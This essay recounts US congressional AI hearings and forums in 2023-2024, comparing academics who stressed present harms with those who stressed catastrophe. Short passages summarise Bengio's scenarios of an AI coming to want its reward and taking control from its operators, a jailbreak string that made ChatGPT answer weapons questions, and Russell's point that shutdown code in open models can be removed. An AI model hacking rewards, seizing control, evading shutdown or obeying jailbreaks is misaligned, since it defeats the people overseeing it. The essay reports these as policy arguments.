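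Senator Heinrich's office counted 22 experts at the first forum in *Heinrich Convenes First Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum*, but the official list is longer. The extra names are probably deputies, since Schumer had asked leaders who could not stay for the afternoon to leave a senior colleague behind, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023).

### The argument over closed doors

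More than 65 senators came to the first forum, but only the four hosts could question the experts. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for "tech giants" a "terrible precedent" for making law, and asked why the hosts had shut out the press. Some journalists dismissed the event as scripted theatre. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who spoke at the fourth, told Miller she was unhappy that the first and most visible forum was unbalanced.

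The organisers defended the guest list and the decision to hold the forums in private. Heinrich's office described the group as "balanced, diverse, and bipartisan". In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, Schumer said the participants had "talked to each other unvarnished".

The claim of balance was wrong for the first forum, where 19 of the 31 people listed came from companies and trade associations and one came from a university. The later forums were more mixed, and companies had a majority at only two of them. Unions outnumbered companies at the workforce forum, where the professors were the economists Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia.

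Privacy may have made people more candid, but they did not all get a fair share of the time. The fourth forum had 16 participants and lasted two hours. Several of them told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, who ran the face-recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of the speaking time, partly because the format was so loose. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity, said she had no time to raise her hand again about discrimination in banking. A hearing guarantees each witness an opening statement and a place in the record. That matters more to a professor than to the head of a large company, who can usually get a meeting with a senator.

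### Innovation, and who it is for

The academics at the innovation forum disagreed about what Congress should worry about. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, Tegmark (2023) divided AI into narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems and uncontrollable ones. He argued that the first two kinds could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had thought of. He proposed requiring developers of highly capable general systems to get independent audits and a licence before release, and to prove that a system was suitable. No one would get a licence to build uncontrollable AI until there were protocols certain to control it. He also wanted a central federal authority, registration of large training runs, liability for developers, and a law stating that Section 230 does not cover what AI generates.

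Tegmark assumes part of what he needs to prove by defining the third category as systems that far exceed people at almost every mental task and "therefore" cannot be controlled. His historical example is also debatable. He blamed weak oversight for the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and blamed the accident for the following 30 years without newly authorised reactors. But American utilities were already cancelling reactors before 1979 because of cost and demand.

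*Remarks delivered by Suresh Venkatasubramanian* (2023) began with people whom technology already harms. Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that work on bias, explanation and privacy had made technology better as well as fairer. He credited most of that work to universities, civil society and journalists, and said the companies that "occupy the bulk of forums like these" had "sat on their hands". He wanted companies to show their work to an independent authority, as makers of cars and drugs do.

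Venkatasubramanian and Tegmark disagreed about access to powerful AI systems. Venkatasubramanian wanted them open to everyone, because decades of experience with secure software show that outsiders find the flaws. Tegmark wanted limits on publishing the weights, the numerical settings that make up a trained model, because publication is irreversible. Experience with software is an imperfect guide here, since a company can patch a faulty program but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

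Nelson (2023), who had led the work on the Blueprint, wrote in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* that "now is not the time to pause", which reads like an answer to Tegmark's letter. She asked for laws on data, audits, discrimination and a duty of care, which Hartzog had also requested.

The other two statements were about resources and work. In *Statement of Rafael Reif, President Emeritus, MIT*, Reif (2023) wanted much more federal money for university research, above all for computing time, which even top universities could not supply. He also wanted easier immigration for scientists and argued that good regulation speeds up a technology's adoption. In *Statement to the US Senate*, Carnegie Mellon professor Forlizzi (2023) described software that tells hotel housekeepers which room to clean next. It sends them up and down corridors with carts weighing 200 to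 300 pounds and assigns them several rooms in a row that need heavy cleaning, which they would have alternated with lighter ones. She wanted workers to be involved in design from the start and to receive more training.

### Predictions about people, and elections

A week later, Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2023) argued in *The urgent need for accountability in predictive AI* that much of the AI used to make decisions about people's lives barely works. He was referring to systems that predict who will repay a loan, commit a crime or do well in a job. Better computers help these systems little, because most use simple statistics and the future depends on things nobody knows yet.

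His main example was a tool from the health software company Epic that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had claimed an accuracy of 76 to 83 percent, but an independent study found 63 percent. These figures measure how often the tool gives a higher risk score to a patient who will develop sepsis than to one who will not, so random guessing would score 50 percent. Tools that predict reoffending score about 70 percent, and a formula using only age and previous arrests does as well. Seth Hain, an Epic vice president, sat at the same forum, but because it was closed, there is no public transcript to show whether he responded.

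Narayanan asked for public lists of automated decision systems, standards for whether they work, a right to have decisions explained and to contest them, and stricter rules for government purchasing. He wrote that none of this needed a new agency, because regulators who know an industry write better rules for it. Marcus, Russell, Bengio and Tegmark disagreed with him about this, but they were mainly discussing general-purpose systems, which do not belong to one industry. Cynthia Rudin of Duke, who spoke at the transparency forum, wanted a firmer rule, and told Miller that the law should forbid opaque models in high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate model that people can understand is possible.

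No professors are on the list for the elections forum. The university participants were Stamos and Ben Ginsberg, an election lawyer and Hoover fellow. Professors raised the subject elsewhere. Rudin worried about believable disinformation on a large scale, and Russell's statement for the December forum cites an estimate that Russia's 2016 campaign against the United States, which cost about $20 million, would now cost closer to $1,000. The estimate covers the cost of producing disinformation and does not show that it would be more persuasive.

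### 6 December: the forum on doomsday scenarios

Bengio and Russell attended the forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" and filed statements, as did Renée Cummings, who teaches data science at the University of Virginia, and Alexander Titus of the University of Southern California. Titus said in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus* (2023) that the views were his own. Huey-Meei Chang, of the Georgetown centre, took part but does not appear in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office. Apart from the hosts, the only senators who attended any of the forum were Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla.

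Schumer began by giving the 17 participants thirty seconds each to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities they put on a disastrous or a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Russell rejected the question. He told Miller that this was a decision problem, unlike predicting the weather, because people are choosing what will happen. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects people to lose control of AGI, gave a figure in double digits. Hodan Omaar, of a technology think tank, compared the danger to the chance of a particle accelerator creating a black hole.

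Russell said that several people had answered zero and that they were almost exactly those with money at stake. There is no public record to check this against, but the written statements partly support him. The investor Martin Casado attacked "AI doomerism" as a belief with little data behind it (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023), and Andrew Ng called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" (*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, 2023). But financial interest does not always lead people to deny the risk, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed that spring's statement on extinction.

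In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) went further than he had in July, calling for developers of potentially catastrophic systems to demonstrate safety before full training as well as before release. He argued that companies would have less reason to pay for safety research if the government had to find the faults itself. He also wanted a one-way off-switch that a regulator could trigger, since a developer might be unscrupulous or earning too much to turn the system off.

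He described three ways a system could acquire harmful goals:

- **On purpose.** Someone tells a powerful system to put its own survival first. Bengio wanted this to be a crime.
- **Through weak safeguards.** Nobody can reliably build in good goals or limits. Researchers had found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question, including how to build weapons.
- **Through training.** Developers cannot check what a system has learned to want from its rewards. It might come to want the reward itself and take control from its operators to get it.

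He wrote that people might also hand over control gradually, as organisations let machines make more decisions to keep up with competitors. He conceded that there are limits to how confident anyone can be about a danger that nobody has reproduced in a laboratory.

Bengio partly acknowledged a difficulty with his main demand, that developers prove a system safe before training it. He wrote that people often do not know an advanced system's properties until someone builds it, so it is unclear how a developer could provide that proof. Read strictly, the rule would stop the largest projects until the science improved. As in July, he proposed using the computing power spent on training to identify the systems that need control. A regulator, not a company's chief executive, would decide whether anyone could publish a powerful model. He argued that governments should know where these models are,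 as they do with uranium.

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, reduced his long July list to one principle, that developers must demonstrate to regulators that their systems are safe. Because "safe" is too vague to test, he would first require proof that a system will not do a few of the things on that list, such as copying itself or defaming real people. He called these conditions necessary but not sufficient. He would also require every copy of an open-source model to register itself and carry code that lets a regulator shut it down. But he wrote that anyone can trivially remove such models' safeguards, and they could presumably remove the shutdown code too.

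In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) told participants that "we can all agree" that competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer if leading companies took a more modular approach. Both professors had filed statements warning that open release of powerful models increases the danger. According to the more careful official summary, participants "varied substantially" in how much they feared catastrophe. Several wanted to keep the focus on existing harms and argued that solving those would prepare the country for later ones.

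### What reached the roadmap

After the last forum, Rounds said the group was considering "five or six" bills but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Schumer had promised legislation within months. The 31-page roadmap of May 2024 makes recommendations, mostly to committees.

| Request | Academics who made it | What the senators recommended |
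|---|---|---|
| Research money and computing for universities | Reif, Venkatasubramanian | **Adopted.** At least $32 billion a year outside defence, and passage of the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers shared computing |
| Laws on personal data | Nelson | **Adopted in principle.** A comprehensive privacy law that includes data minimisation |
| A say for workers | Forlizzi | **Adopted as encouragement.** Consult workers when developing and using AI |
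| Proof that decision systems work, and explanations | Narayanan, Rudin | **Softened.** Case-by-case rules for high-risk uses if necessary; testing for systems the government buys |
| Proof of safety before release | Russell, Bengio, Tegmark | **Softened.** Companies should test; committees should work out when to require it |
| Liability for developers | Tegmark | **Softened.** Committees should consider whether the law needs new standards |
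| Licences and a central AI regulator | Tegmark, Bengio | **Dropped** |
| A shutdown mechanism for regulators | Bengio, Russell | **Dropped** |

"Adopted" here means that the recommendation matches the request. The senators did not credit individual professors, and others wanted the same things. The senators reported that everyone at the innovation forum agreed on spending at least $32 billion a year by 2026, although Reif had written that he had no precise figure to recommend. Requests for money, which companies also wanted, fared best, and those that would have let a regulator stop a product fared worst.

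On safety, the senators asked for less than Russell and Bengio, who had wanted companies to satisfy a regulator. The senators encouraged companies not to release systems that "cannot meet industry standards", which an industry can set low for itself. On liability, they did not mention online services' immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The only "Section 230" in their roadmap is part of a defence act and concerns careers for digital engineers.

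The senators' introduction mentions "potential doomsday scenarios", and they asked committees to consider rules based on what systems can do, covering short-, medium- and long-term risks. Their main passage on AGI is in the chapter on national security. They noted that experts do not agree on what AGI is, and asked committees to define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it would be, and then develop a policy. Russell had objected in December to making the forecast before the decision. The senators had a practical reason for this order, since a law that applies to AGI needs a definition of it. Bengio's threshold, based on computing power, was meant to let regulators act without a definition.

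The senators were bolder about foreign adversaries. They asked committees to work out when a powerful AI system should be classified, as some nuclear data is, and when its export should be controlled. Bengio's comparison with uranium also covered domestic companies.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the roadmap seriously. Writing as thezvi in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, he told readers to read it for themselves because it was important, though "not strictly a bill". He saw its common theme as a wish for both the benefits of AI and protection from its risks, an attitude he described as "why not both?" After the innovation forum, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had told Miller that the exercise was worth doing, but that the important part would come when Congress started "putting pen to paper".

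## Late 2023: professors who put present harms first

At Schumer's forum on doomsday scenarios, several participants wanted the Senate to concentrate on harm that AI was already doing. Researchers had been telling Congress about such harm since before ChatGPT existed. In May 2019 Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate researcher at MIT and the founder of the campaign group the Algorithmic Justice League, testified about facial recognition to the House Oversight and Reform Committee. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All three misjudged fewer than 1 in 100 light-skinned men, but the worst misjudged about 35 in 100 dark-skinned women. Buolamwini wanted Congress to restrict the government's use of facial recognition.

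She had tested products already on sale and shown which people they worked poorly for. Academics with similar priorities testified in late 2023, but by then Congress was also hearing from professors who feared that people would lose control of AI.

### Three professors on the philosophy of AI

On 8 November 2023 Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, held a hearing on the history and ethics of AI. The committee's *The Philosophy of AI* (2023) lists three witnesses, all professors and none speaking for a company: the economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT, the constitutional lawyer Margaret Hu of William & Mary Law School, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh.

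Acemoglu (2023), in *Written Testimony*, wrote that automation caused more than half of the rise in American wage inequality since 1980, and perhaps as much as three quarters. He did not think automation always has this effect. Henry Ford's electrical machinery took over some manual jobs, but his factories also needed people for design, inspection, quality control and accounting. Wages rose for most groups after the Second World War because companies created new tasks for workers as fast as they automated old ones. Since the 1980s, he argued, companies have used computers mostly to automate.

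He proposed steering AI towards helping workers. An electrician, for example, could diagnose rare faults with a system that draws on thousands of similar cases. But companies had little reason to build such tools. By his estimate, a firm and its workers pay 25 to 30 percent in tax on labour, while a firm that buys equipment or computers pays about 5 percent. He wanted Congress to equalise the two rates, tax digital advertising, give people property rights in their data, limit surveillance at work, and use antitrust law against dominant firms.

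Acemoglu also asked for a new federal agency, which would pay for research as the National Institutes of Health do in medicine. Marcus and Altman wanted an agency to approve or license AI systems, and MeriTalk's *Hill Witnesses Call for Creation of Federal AI Agency* could give the impression that Acemoglu had joined them.

Acemoglu did not believe that machines would match people at all mental tasks within the next several decades, and he thought pursuing that goal distracted the industry from more useful work. Three years later, that forecast looks doubtful, but his argument does not depend on it. A company that sets out to match people will tend to build tools that replace them, whether or not it fully succeeds. His evidence was weaker because, as he acknowledged, most of it came from robots and office software, though he also cited early signs that workplaces adopting AI were cutting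 back on hiring. The case for putting present harms first therefore included a forecast too, although one backed by decades of economic data. He was still making that case in February 2026, when he told a Brookings Institution event that Americans were right to worry about their jobs (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

Hu (2023), in *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, argued that AI is a way of governing as much as a technology, because officials and companies use it to make decisions about people who often cannot see how it works or challenge the result. The Constitution divides power and lets citizens contest its use, whereas AI can move power to private firms without a vote. "Either the Law governs AI, or AI governs the Law," she wrote. Her testimony was the most abstract of the three, and she did not ask for a particular bill in her written statement. When senators questioned her, she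 suggested amending the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to cover discrimination by automated systems, and perhaps amending the Constitution to protect privacy. She also wanted rules that anticipate harm, because courts usually act after it has happened.

### Vallor's case against the extinction story

Vallor (2023) addressed the dispute among academics most directly. In *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*, she listed harms from automated systems that researchers had already documented, including false arrests, lost jobs, bankruptcies, suicides and the removal of children from innocent families. The benefits had been slower to arrive. IBM's medical AI, which people in 2015 expected to outperform doctors, had failed within a few years. She argued that researchers understood the causes of the harms fairly well and had spent a decade building tools to find and reduce them, but that companies used the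 tools only sporadically.

She blamed politicians more than companies, writing that if a dog chases a child on a bicycle, the fault lies with the owner who didn't leash it. But she was suspicious of AI companies that warned of human extinction while arguing that regulation would slow their work on preventing it. She thought they were asking the public to stand aside and trust them. Several had cut their ethics teams in 2022 and 2023 and then sought outside money to study the risks of future models. Her suspicion is hard to reconcile with Altman's request in May for a licensing agency, although the licences he proposed would not have covered any product then on sale.

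She called many of the claims about AI destroying humanity "wildly exaggerated and scientifically unsound" and thought people did serious harm if they used them to draw attention away from climate change and nuclear weapons. Yet she chose not to press the point, because careless use of AI could weaken people's ability to deal with those dangers. She also disagreed with optimists such as Yann LeCun of Meta, who thought AI posed no grave threat because existing tools were unlikely to lead to human-level intelligence. She thought the danger came from people's failing confidence that they could govern themselves. If AI really did threaten human survival, she wrote, the worst response would be to believe that nobody could control it.

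Bengio and Russell would have agreed with that last point, since they had gone to the Senate to ask for controls. They disagreed with Vallor mainly over what makes a machine dangerous. She objected to calling a system "superhuman" for outperforming people at many tasks when it has no conscience, no sense of justice and no capacity to take responsibility. Her objection is a good argument against replacing judges with software, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, because a very capable system without a conscience is what Russell feared.

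Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, asked the only direct question about extinction. *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (Adkins, 2023) includes a transcript of the exchange. Johnson said that a few smart people were warning that AI might destroy humanity, and asked the witnesses to respond. Vallor said she expected AI to worsen inequality and the decline in social mobility, and then spoke about airline safety. Johnson replied that regulating transport was completely different from regulating something that learns and might become self-aware. He doubted that "this dysfunctional place" would find the right answers, and left soon afterwards.

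Vallor had not answered the question, and she later conceded that Congress could not copy aviation rules for AI. Acemoglu returned to it after Johnson spoke. He thought AI could be regulated, but less easily than earlier technologies, partly because people had become "mesmerized" by the idea of a general intelligence that would solve their problems. None of the three explained to the senators why the warnings were wrong.

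### Rumman Chowdhury before House Oversight

Four weeks later, on 6 December, a House Oversight subcommittee discussed how federal agencies should buy and use AI. On the same day, Schumer was asking experts for their p(doom). President Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the White House budget office had drafted guidance for agencies. The subcommittee's chair, the South Carolina Republican Nancy Mace, called five witnesses. Rumman Chowdhury, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, was the only minority witness. The others were Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor; a think-tank economist; and representatives of two trade associations. The associations were BSA, which represents business software companies, and the Alliance for Digital Innovation, whose members sell technology to the government.

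According to the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024), Chowdhury made four requests:

- The United States should pay for public projects on responsible AI that anyone in the world can use, as Singapore was doing.
- Congress should give NIST much more money and keep the new AI Safety Institute there. Britain had set aside £100 million for its own institute.
- The government should help to create a community of independent auditors, with secure access to companies' models. They would use methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.
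- Agencies should have to meet a minimum standard before using AI in high-risk decisions.

Her last and most original request was for a standard under which an agency would first ask whether an AI system would do better than the same money spent on improving the existing system. She called AI "a hammer in search of a nail". She based the standard on *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about aptitude tests that excluded Black workers, whether or not the employer intended it. Agencies would likewise have to look for unfair results, including unintended ones.

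All five witnesses thought the executive order was a good start, and BSA's Kate Goodloe supported NIST as strongly as Chowdhury did. But the trade associations assumed that agencies should use more AI. Goodloe wanted agencies to buy products already on the market. Ross Nodurft, of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, warned that the draft guidance would deter suppliers. He wanted to exempt some cybersecurity uses and to let companies give agencies a summary of their training data instead of the data itself. The auditors Chowdhury wanted would have had much closer access to companies' systems. But Goodloe asked Congress for a law on private companies that develop or use high-risk AI, which went further than any of Chowdhury's four requests. Goodloe did not tell the members what the law should require.

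Ho worried more about red tape than Chowdhury did. The draft guidance would have let people opt out of AI and have a human decide. Ho pointed out that the Postal Service has used machines to read handwritten postcodes since 1965, and that human officials wrongly deny food aid 44 percent of the time. Both examples could fit Chowdhury's test, because it compares the machine with the people it would replace.

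Chowdhury also ran Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems for clients and had helped lead a public red-teaming event that August. Her third request would have increased demand for this kind of work. She told the members about the organisation herself.

Near the end, Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, described a public fear that AI would become fully autonomous or even sentient, and asked if concerns about general intelligence and "AI existentialism" were well-founded. "In short, no," Chowdhury said. She said the well-founded concerns were discrimination in surveillance, criminal justice, healthcare, finance and education. By bringing up sentience, Lee made the fear easy to dismiss, though Russell's argument does not require a machine to be sentient. In her opening statement, which was more moderate, Chowdhury had asked the Safety Institute to study future risks as well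 as bias and discrimination.

### Evidence now, or severity later

Those who put present harms first can point to evidence. Congress can find out how often a hiring system rejects women, pass a law, and check whether the number falls, but it cannot do this for a disaster that has never happened. Vallor's history of steamboats adds a practical reason to start with present harms. Early steam engines exploded in ways that even experts often could not predict. Congress began regulating them in 1838, but its first attempts were flawed and the system took decades to mature. If regulating AI takes as long, a government that waits for agreement about distant dangers will not have working institutions when it needs them.

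Those who put catastrophe first can answer that steamboat inspectors learned from explosions, but nobody could learn from a permanent loss of control. The Dutch were able to learn from a case Vallor described, in which an algorithm used to police childcare benefits caused immense suffering to thousands of innocent families. The government resigned over it in 2021, and the country then adopted a way of assessing such systems before officials use them, though this came too late for those families.

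The possible scale of a disaster matters too. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, far more than any documented harm from AI. But this figure depends on the probability, which the experts at Schumer's forum had disagreed about widely. Congress would also need to know how much a particular law would reduce the risk, which is even harder to estimate.

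The two sides differ most over whether society can safely rely on learning from its mistakes. Vallor's examples support both views. Aviation became safe after many crashes, but she also praised the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons and scientists' voluntary halt to editing genes that children would inherit. In the latter two cases, people acted to prevent harm before it happened on a large scale, which is what Bengio was asking for.

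### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Vallor's evidence that concern about extinction diverts resources from present harms came from company budgets. Firms had cut the teams that worked on existing products and later promoted research on future ones. She did not show that one decision caused the other, and the companies could have cut ethics staff simply to save money.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a different version of the claim in a 2025 paper in PNAS. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that the public can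 worry about only one of these at a time. It doesn't settle the matter for Congress, where committees have limited time for hearings.

The record for 2023 gives little sign that long-term risk crowded out present harms in Washington. Only one of Schumer's nine forums was about long-term risk, and the executive order covered both civil rights and models that could help to make weapons. Blumenthal, who took the warnings of catastrophe more seriously than most senators, said in July that the dangers were "not just extinction", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Some academics also declined to choose between the two concerns. Anton Korinek spoke at the workforce forum while much of the AI world was watching a safety summit in Britain. In *Anton Korinek’s statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, Korinek (2023) called safety important "but not enough", because the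 country also had to prepare for what advanced AI would do to jobs.

### Shared remedies and the fight over licences

Although they disagreed about the danger, the two groups often asked Congress for the same things.

| Remedy | Witnesses who stressed present harms | Witnesses who stressed catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before use | Vallor: assess the effect on people's basic rights, starting with government systems | Bengio: document safety before training and before release |
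| Independent audits | Vallor: throughout the life of a high-risk system; Chowdhury: a trained community of auditors | Bengio and Tegmark: audits of the most capable models |
| Outside access | Chowdhury: secure access to models | Russell: researchers can study chatbots and social media platforms |
| Incident reports | Ho: compulsory, as for medical devices; Vallor: an early warning system | Bengio and Russell: agreed that companies should report serious incidents |
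| Liability | Vallor: easier redress, so that developers bear the costs of avoidable harm | Tegmark: liability for developers |

An auditor checking an AI system for racial bias needs different skills from one checking whether it helps people make biological weapons, but both need a legal right to examine the system. A law granting that right would have served both groups.

The professors disagreed over licences. Bengio and Tegmark wanted them for the most capable models. Ho opposed this before the House subcommittee, saying that a licensing system that favoured a few well-equipped companies would obstruct safety research, limit competition and leave the government knowing even less than the industry. He thought the best accountability came from "oversight by many". Acemoglu had not discussed licences, but he feared that a few companies would dominate AI, take most of the profits and control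 what people know. He thought open-source models and many small providers would at least prevent a monopoly.

Bengio also feared concentrated power, but he thought letting anyone download a powerful model was more dangerous. The two fears lead to opposite rules on open release, and no wording of a law can fully reconcile them. Not everyone who put present harms first opposed licences; Hartzog had supported them in September.

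Reporting rules offered a possible compromise because they would inform the government without giving it a veto. At a House Science Committee hearing in June 2023, where Chowdhury also testified, Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, proposed that companies report very large training runs, such as those using more than 10^26 calculations (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Ho's incident reports would tell the government what had gone wrong once people were using a system, which he thought would help it "tell fact from fiction" about AI's harms. They would suit problems such as biased loan decisions and driverless car faults, which happen often enough to reveal a pattern. They would help with a catastrophe only if smaller failures came first and companies reported them.

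## 2024: the House task force and the hearing with former insiders

In February 2024, while the Senate's working group was still writing its roadmap, the House began its own inquiry. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each appointed 12 members to a Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. They asked it how the United States could keep its lead in AI and what guardrails might be appropriate against current and emerging threats, according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), from Jeffries's office. The task force reported on 17 December. Before then, university researchers testified in public at two Senate-led hearings, one mostly about economic growth and the other about what AI companies do out of public view.

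### How the task force took evidence

The task force's two leaders knew more about computing than most members of Congress. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair, has a master's degree in AI and founded a video game company. Ted Lieu, the Democratic co-chair, studied computer science. Another member, Bill Foster, was a particle physicist before entering politics. The 24 members came from 20 House committees, according to Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, so the task force avoided the problem that no single committee's jurisdiction covers all of AI.

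The task force consulted more than 100 experts, including academics, legal scholars, business leaders, and officials. Lieu said the report came out of conversations with experts, research, and analysis among the members. The consultations were more like briefings than hearings. By contrast, even Schumer's closed Insight Forums had produced written statements under their authors' names.

### June: a hearing about growth

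On 4 June 2024 the Joint Economic Committee, whose members come from both chambers, held a hearing on how AI could raise growth and improve government. Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the four hosts of the Insight Forums, chaired the committee. Gabby Miller, the journalist who tracked those forums, published a transcript, *Joint Hearing on "Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth"* (2024).

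Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, was the only witness the committee listed under a university. Heinrich said when introducing her that she had also founded a company that makes educational products for children with special needs. Howard's main worry was a shortage of people who understand AI. She said that hiring talent from abroad was no longer a solution, because other countries faced the same shortage, and that employers too often recruited new staff when they could train the ones they had. As evidence, she cited her own college, where she said extra teaching for students with gaps in their school courses had measurably raised the share who stayed in engineering and graduated. She wanted the government to pay for AI training on the scale of the response to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957.

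Brian Miller, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University's hospital, is a borderline academic witness. The committee listed him as a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, and he said he spoke for neither institution. He had just finished a week of night shifts, which he compared to flying a 747 with no autopilot. He said hospitals' labour productivity had been flat or falling in most of the previous 25 years, and that a family doctor would need 26.7 hours a day to do everything expected of them. He wanted software to take over notes, coding and billing, and to help read mammograms. He thought strict regulation at this stage would be like "putting airbags in cars in 1920", and that agencies such as the FDA should use their existing powers. A year earlier, Marcus had cited the FDA as the model for a new approval system.

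Neither of them talked about loss of control, and the subject of the hearing gave them little reason to. Howard argued that rules build trust because they set expectations and attach consequences to breaking them, although she conceded that some companies would simply pay the fines. She said that 17 states had passed 29 AI laws in five years, and called it a problem that states would keep writing their own rules if Congress did not act.

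Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made the same complaint on the same panel, but he proposed a "learning period moratorium" on new AI agencies, licences and liability rules, and suggested that it should also override burdensome state laws. Howard wanted federal rules to fill the gap that states were filling, whereas under Thierer's plan Congress could have overridden the state laws and put very little in their place. This difference became much more important in 2025, when Congress argued over preemption.

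### September: four people who had seen the companies from inside

Senator Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee held its sixth AI hearing of that Congress on 17 September 2024, according to his office's announcement, *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses for the hearing, whose subject was "Insiders' Perspectives". All four had worked for an AI company or helped govern one, but none spoke on behalf of one.

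Two of the four held university posts. Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent until November 2023. David Evan Harris taught at the University of California, Berkeley, and had worked at Meta on misinformation and responsible AI. The committee listed him under his other job, as senior policy adviser to the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group. The other two were William Saunders, who had left OpenAI's technical staff that February, and Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team. Google dismissed Mitchell in 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Her colleague Timnit Gebru had left shortly before, in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models.

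Toner told the senators that people inside the leading companies thought about AI very differently from the public. She said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took seriously the goal of building a machine as capable as a person. Many of their staff expected to reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Many also believed that success would at least disrupt society enormously and could at worst cause human extinction. Blumenthal's subcommittee had heard such forecasts in 2023 from Bengio, and from Amodei about his own company's models. Toner added that these opinions were common among the people doing the work. Her testimony is evidence of what those people believed and makes it harder to dismiss talk of extinction as marketing, but it does not show that their timetable is correct.

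Toner also cited her time on OpenAI's board, which she said had taught her how fragile a company's internal guardrails are when money is at stake. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and Toner left the board. Altman had told the Senate that May that a nonprofit board fully controlled the company, but the episode is good evidence that its control was much weaker in practice. It is less useful as evidence about safety, because a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about the safety of its products.

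Saunders gave the most concrete account of internal practice. "Security was not prioritized when I was at OpenAI," he said, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024). He described long periods in which he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. In July 2023, Amodei had asked Congress to make companies meet strict cybersecurity standards. By Saunders's account, OpenAI, a competitor of Amodei's company, would have failed a basic one, though nobody from OpenAI was on the panel to reply.

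Saunders also pointed to o1, a model OpenAI had announced five days earlier. OpenAI's own tests had found that it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and Saunders said it was the first system to show steps towards that kind of risk. OpenAI had rated the danger "medium", a level at which its rules allowed release. Amodei had forecast in 2023 that such help would become serious within two to three years. The result roughly fit that forecast, although help for experts is a smaller danger than help for amateurs.

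### What the insiders asked for

Toner called her proposals building blocks, and most of them would have been familiar to anyone who had followed the previous year's testimony.

| Toner's request | Academics who had already asked for something similar |
|---|---|
| Transparency rules for developers of high-stakes AI | Marcus, on training data |
| Money for research on how to measure and test AI | Chowdhury, through NIST |
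| Support for rigorous outside audits | Chowdhury, Vallor, Bengio |
| Stronger protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Hartzog |
| More technical expertise in government | Calo, who wanted the Office of Technology Assessment back |
| Clearer rules on who is liable for harm | Tegmark, Vallor |

None of Toner's six proposals would let a regulator stop a company from releasing a model. Her forecast was nearly as alarming as Bengio's, but her proposals were much closer to what the Senate's roadmap had accepted in May, and a senator who doubted the forecast could still have voted for all of them. Their weakness is that transparency, audits and testing only reveal a danger. Someone then has to act on it, and Toner's account of OpenAI's board suggests that the company might not.

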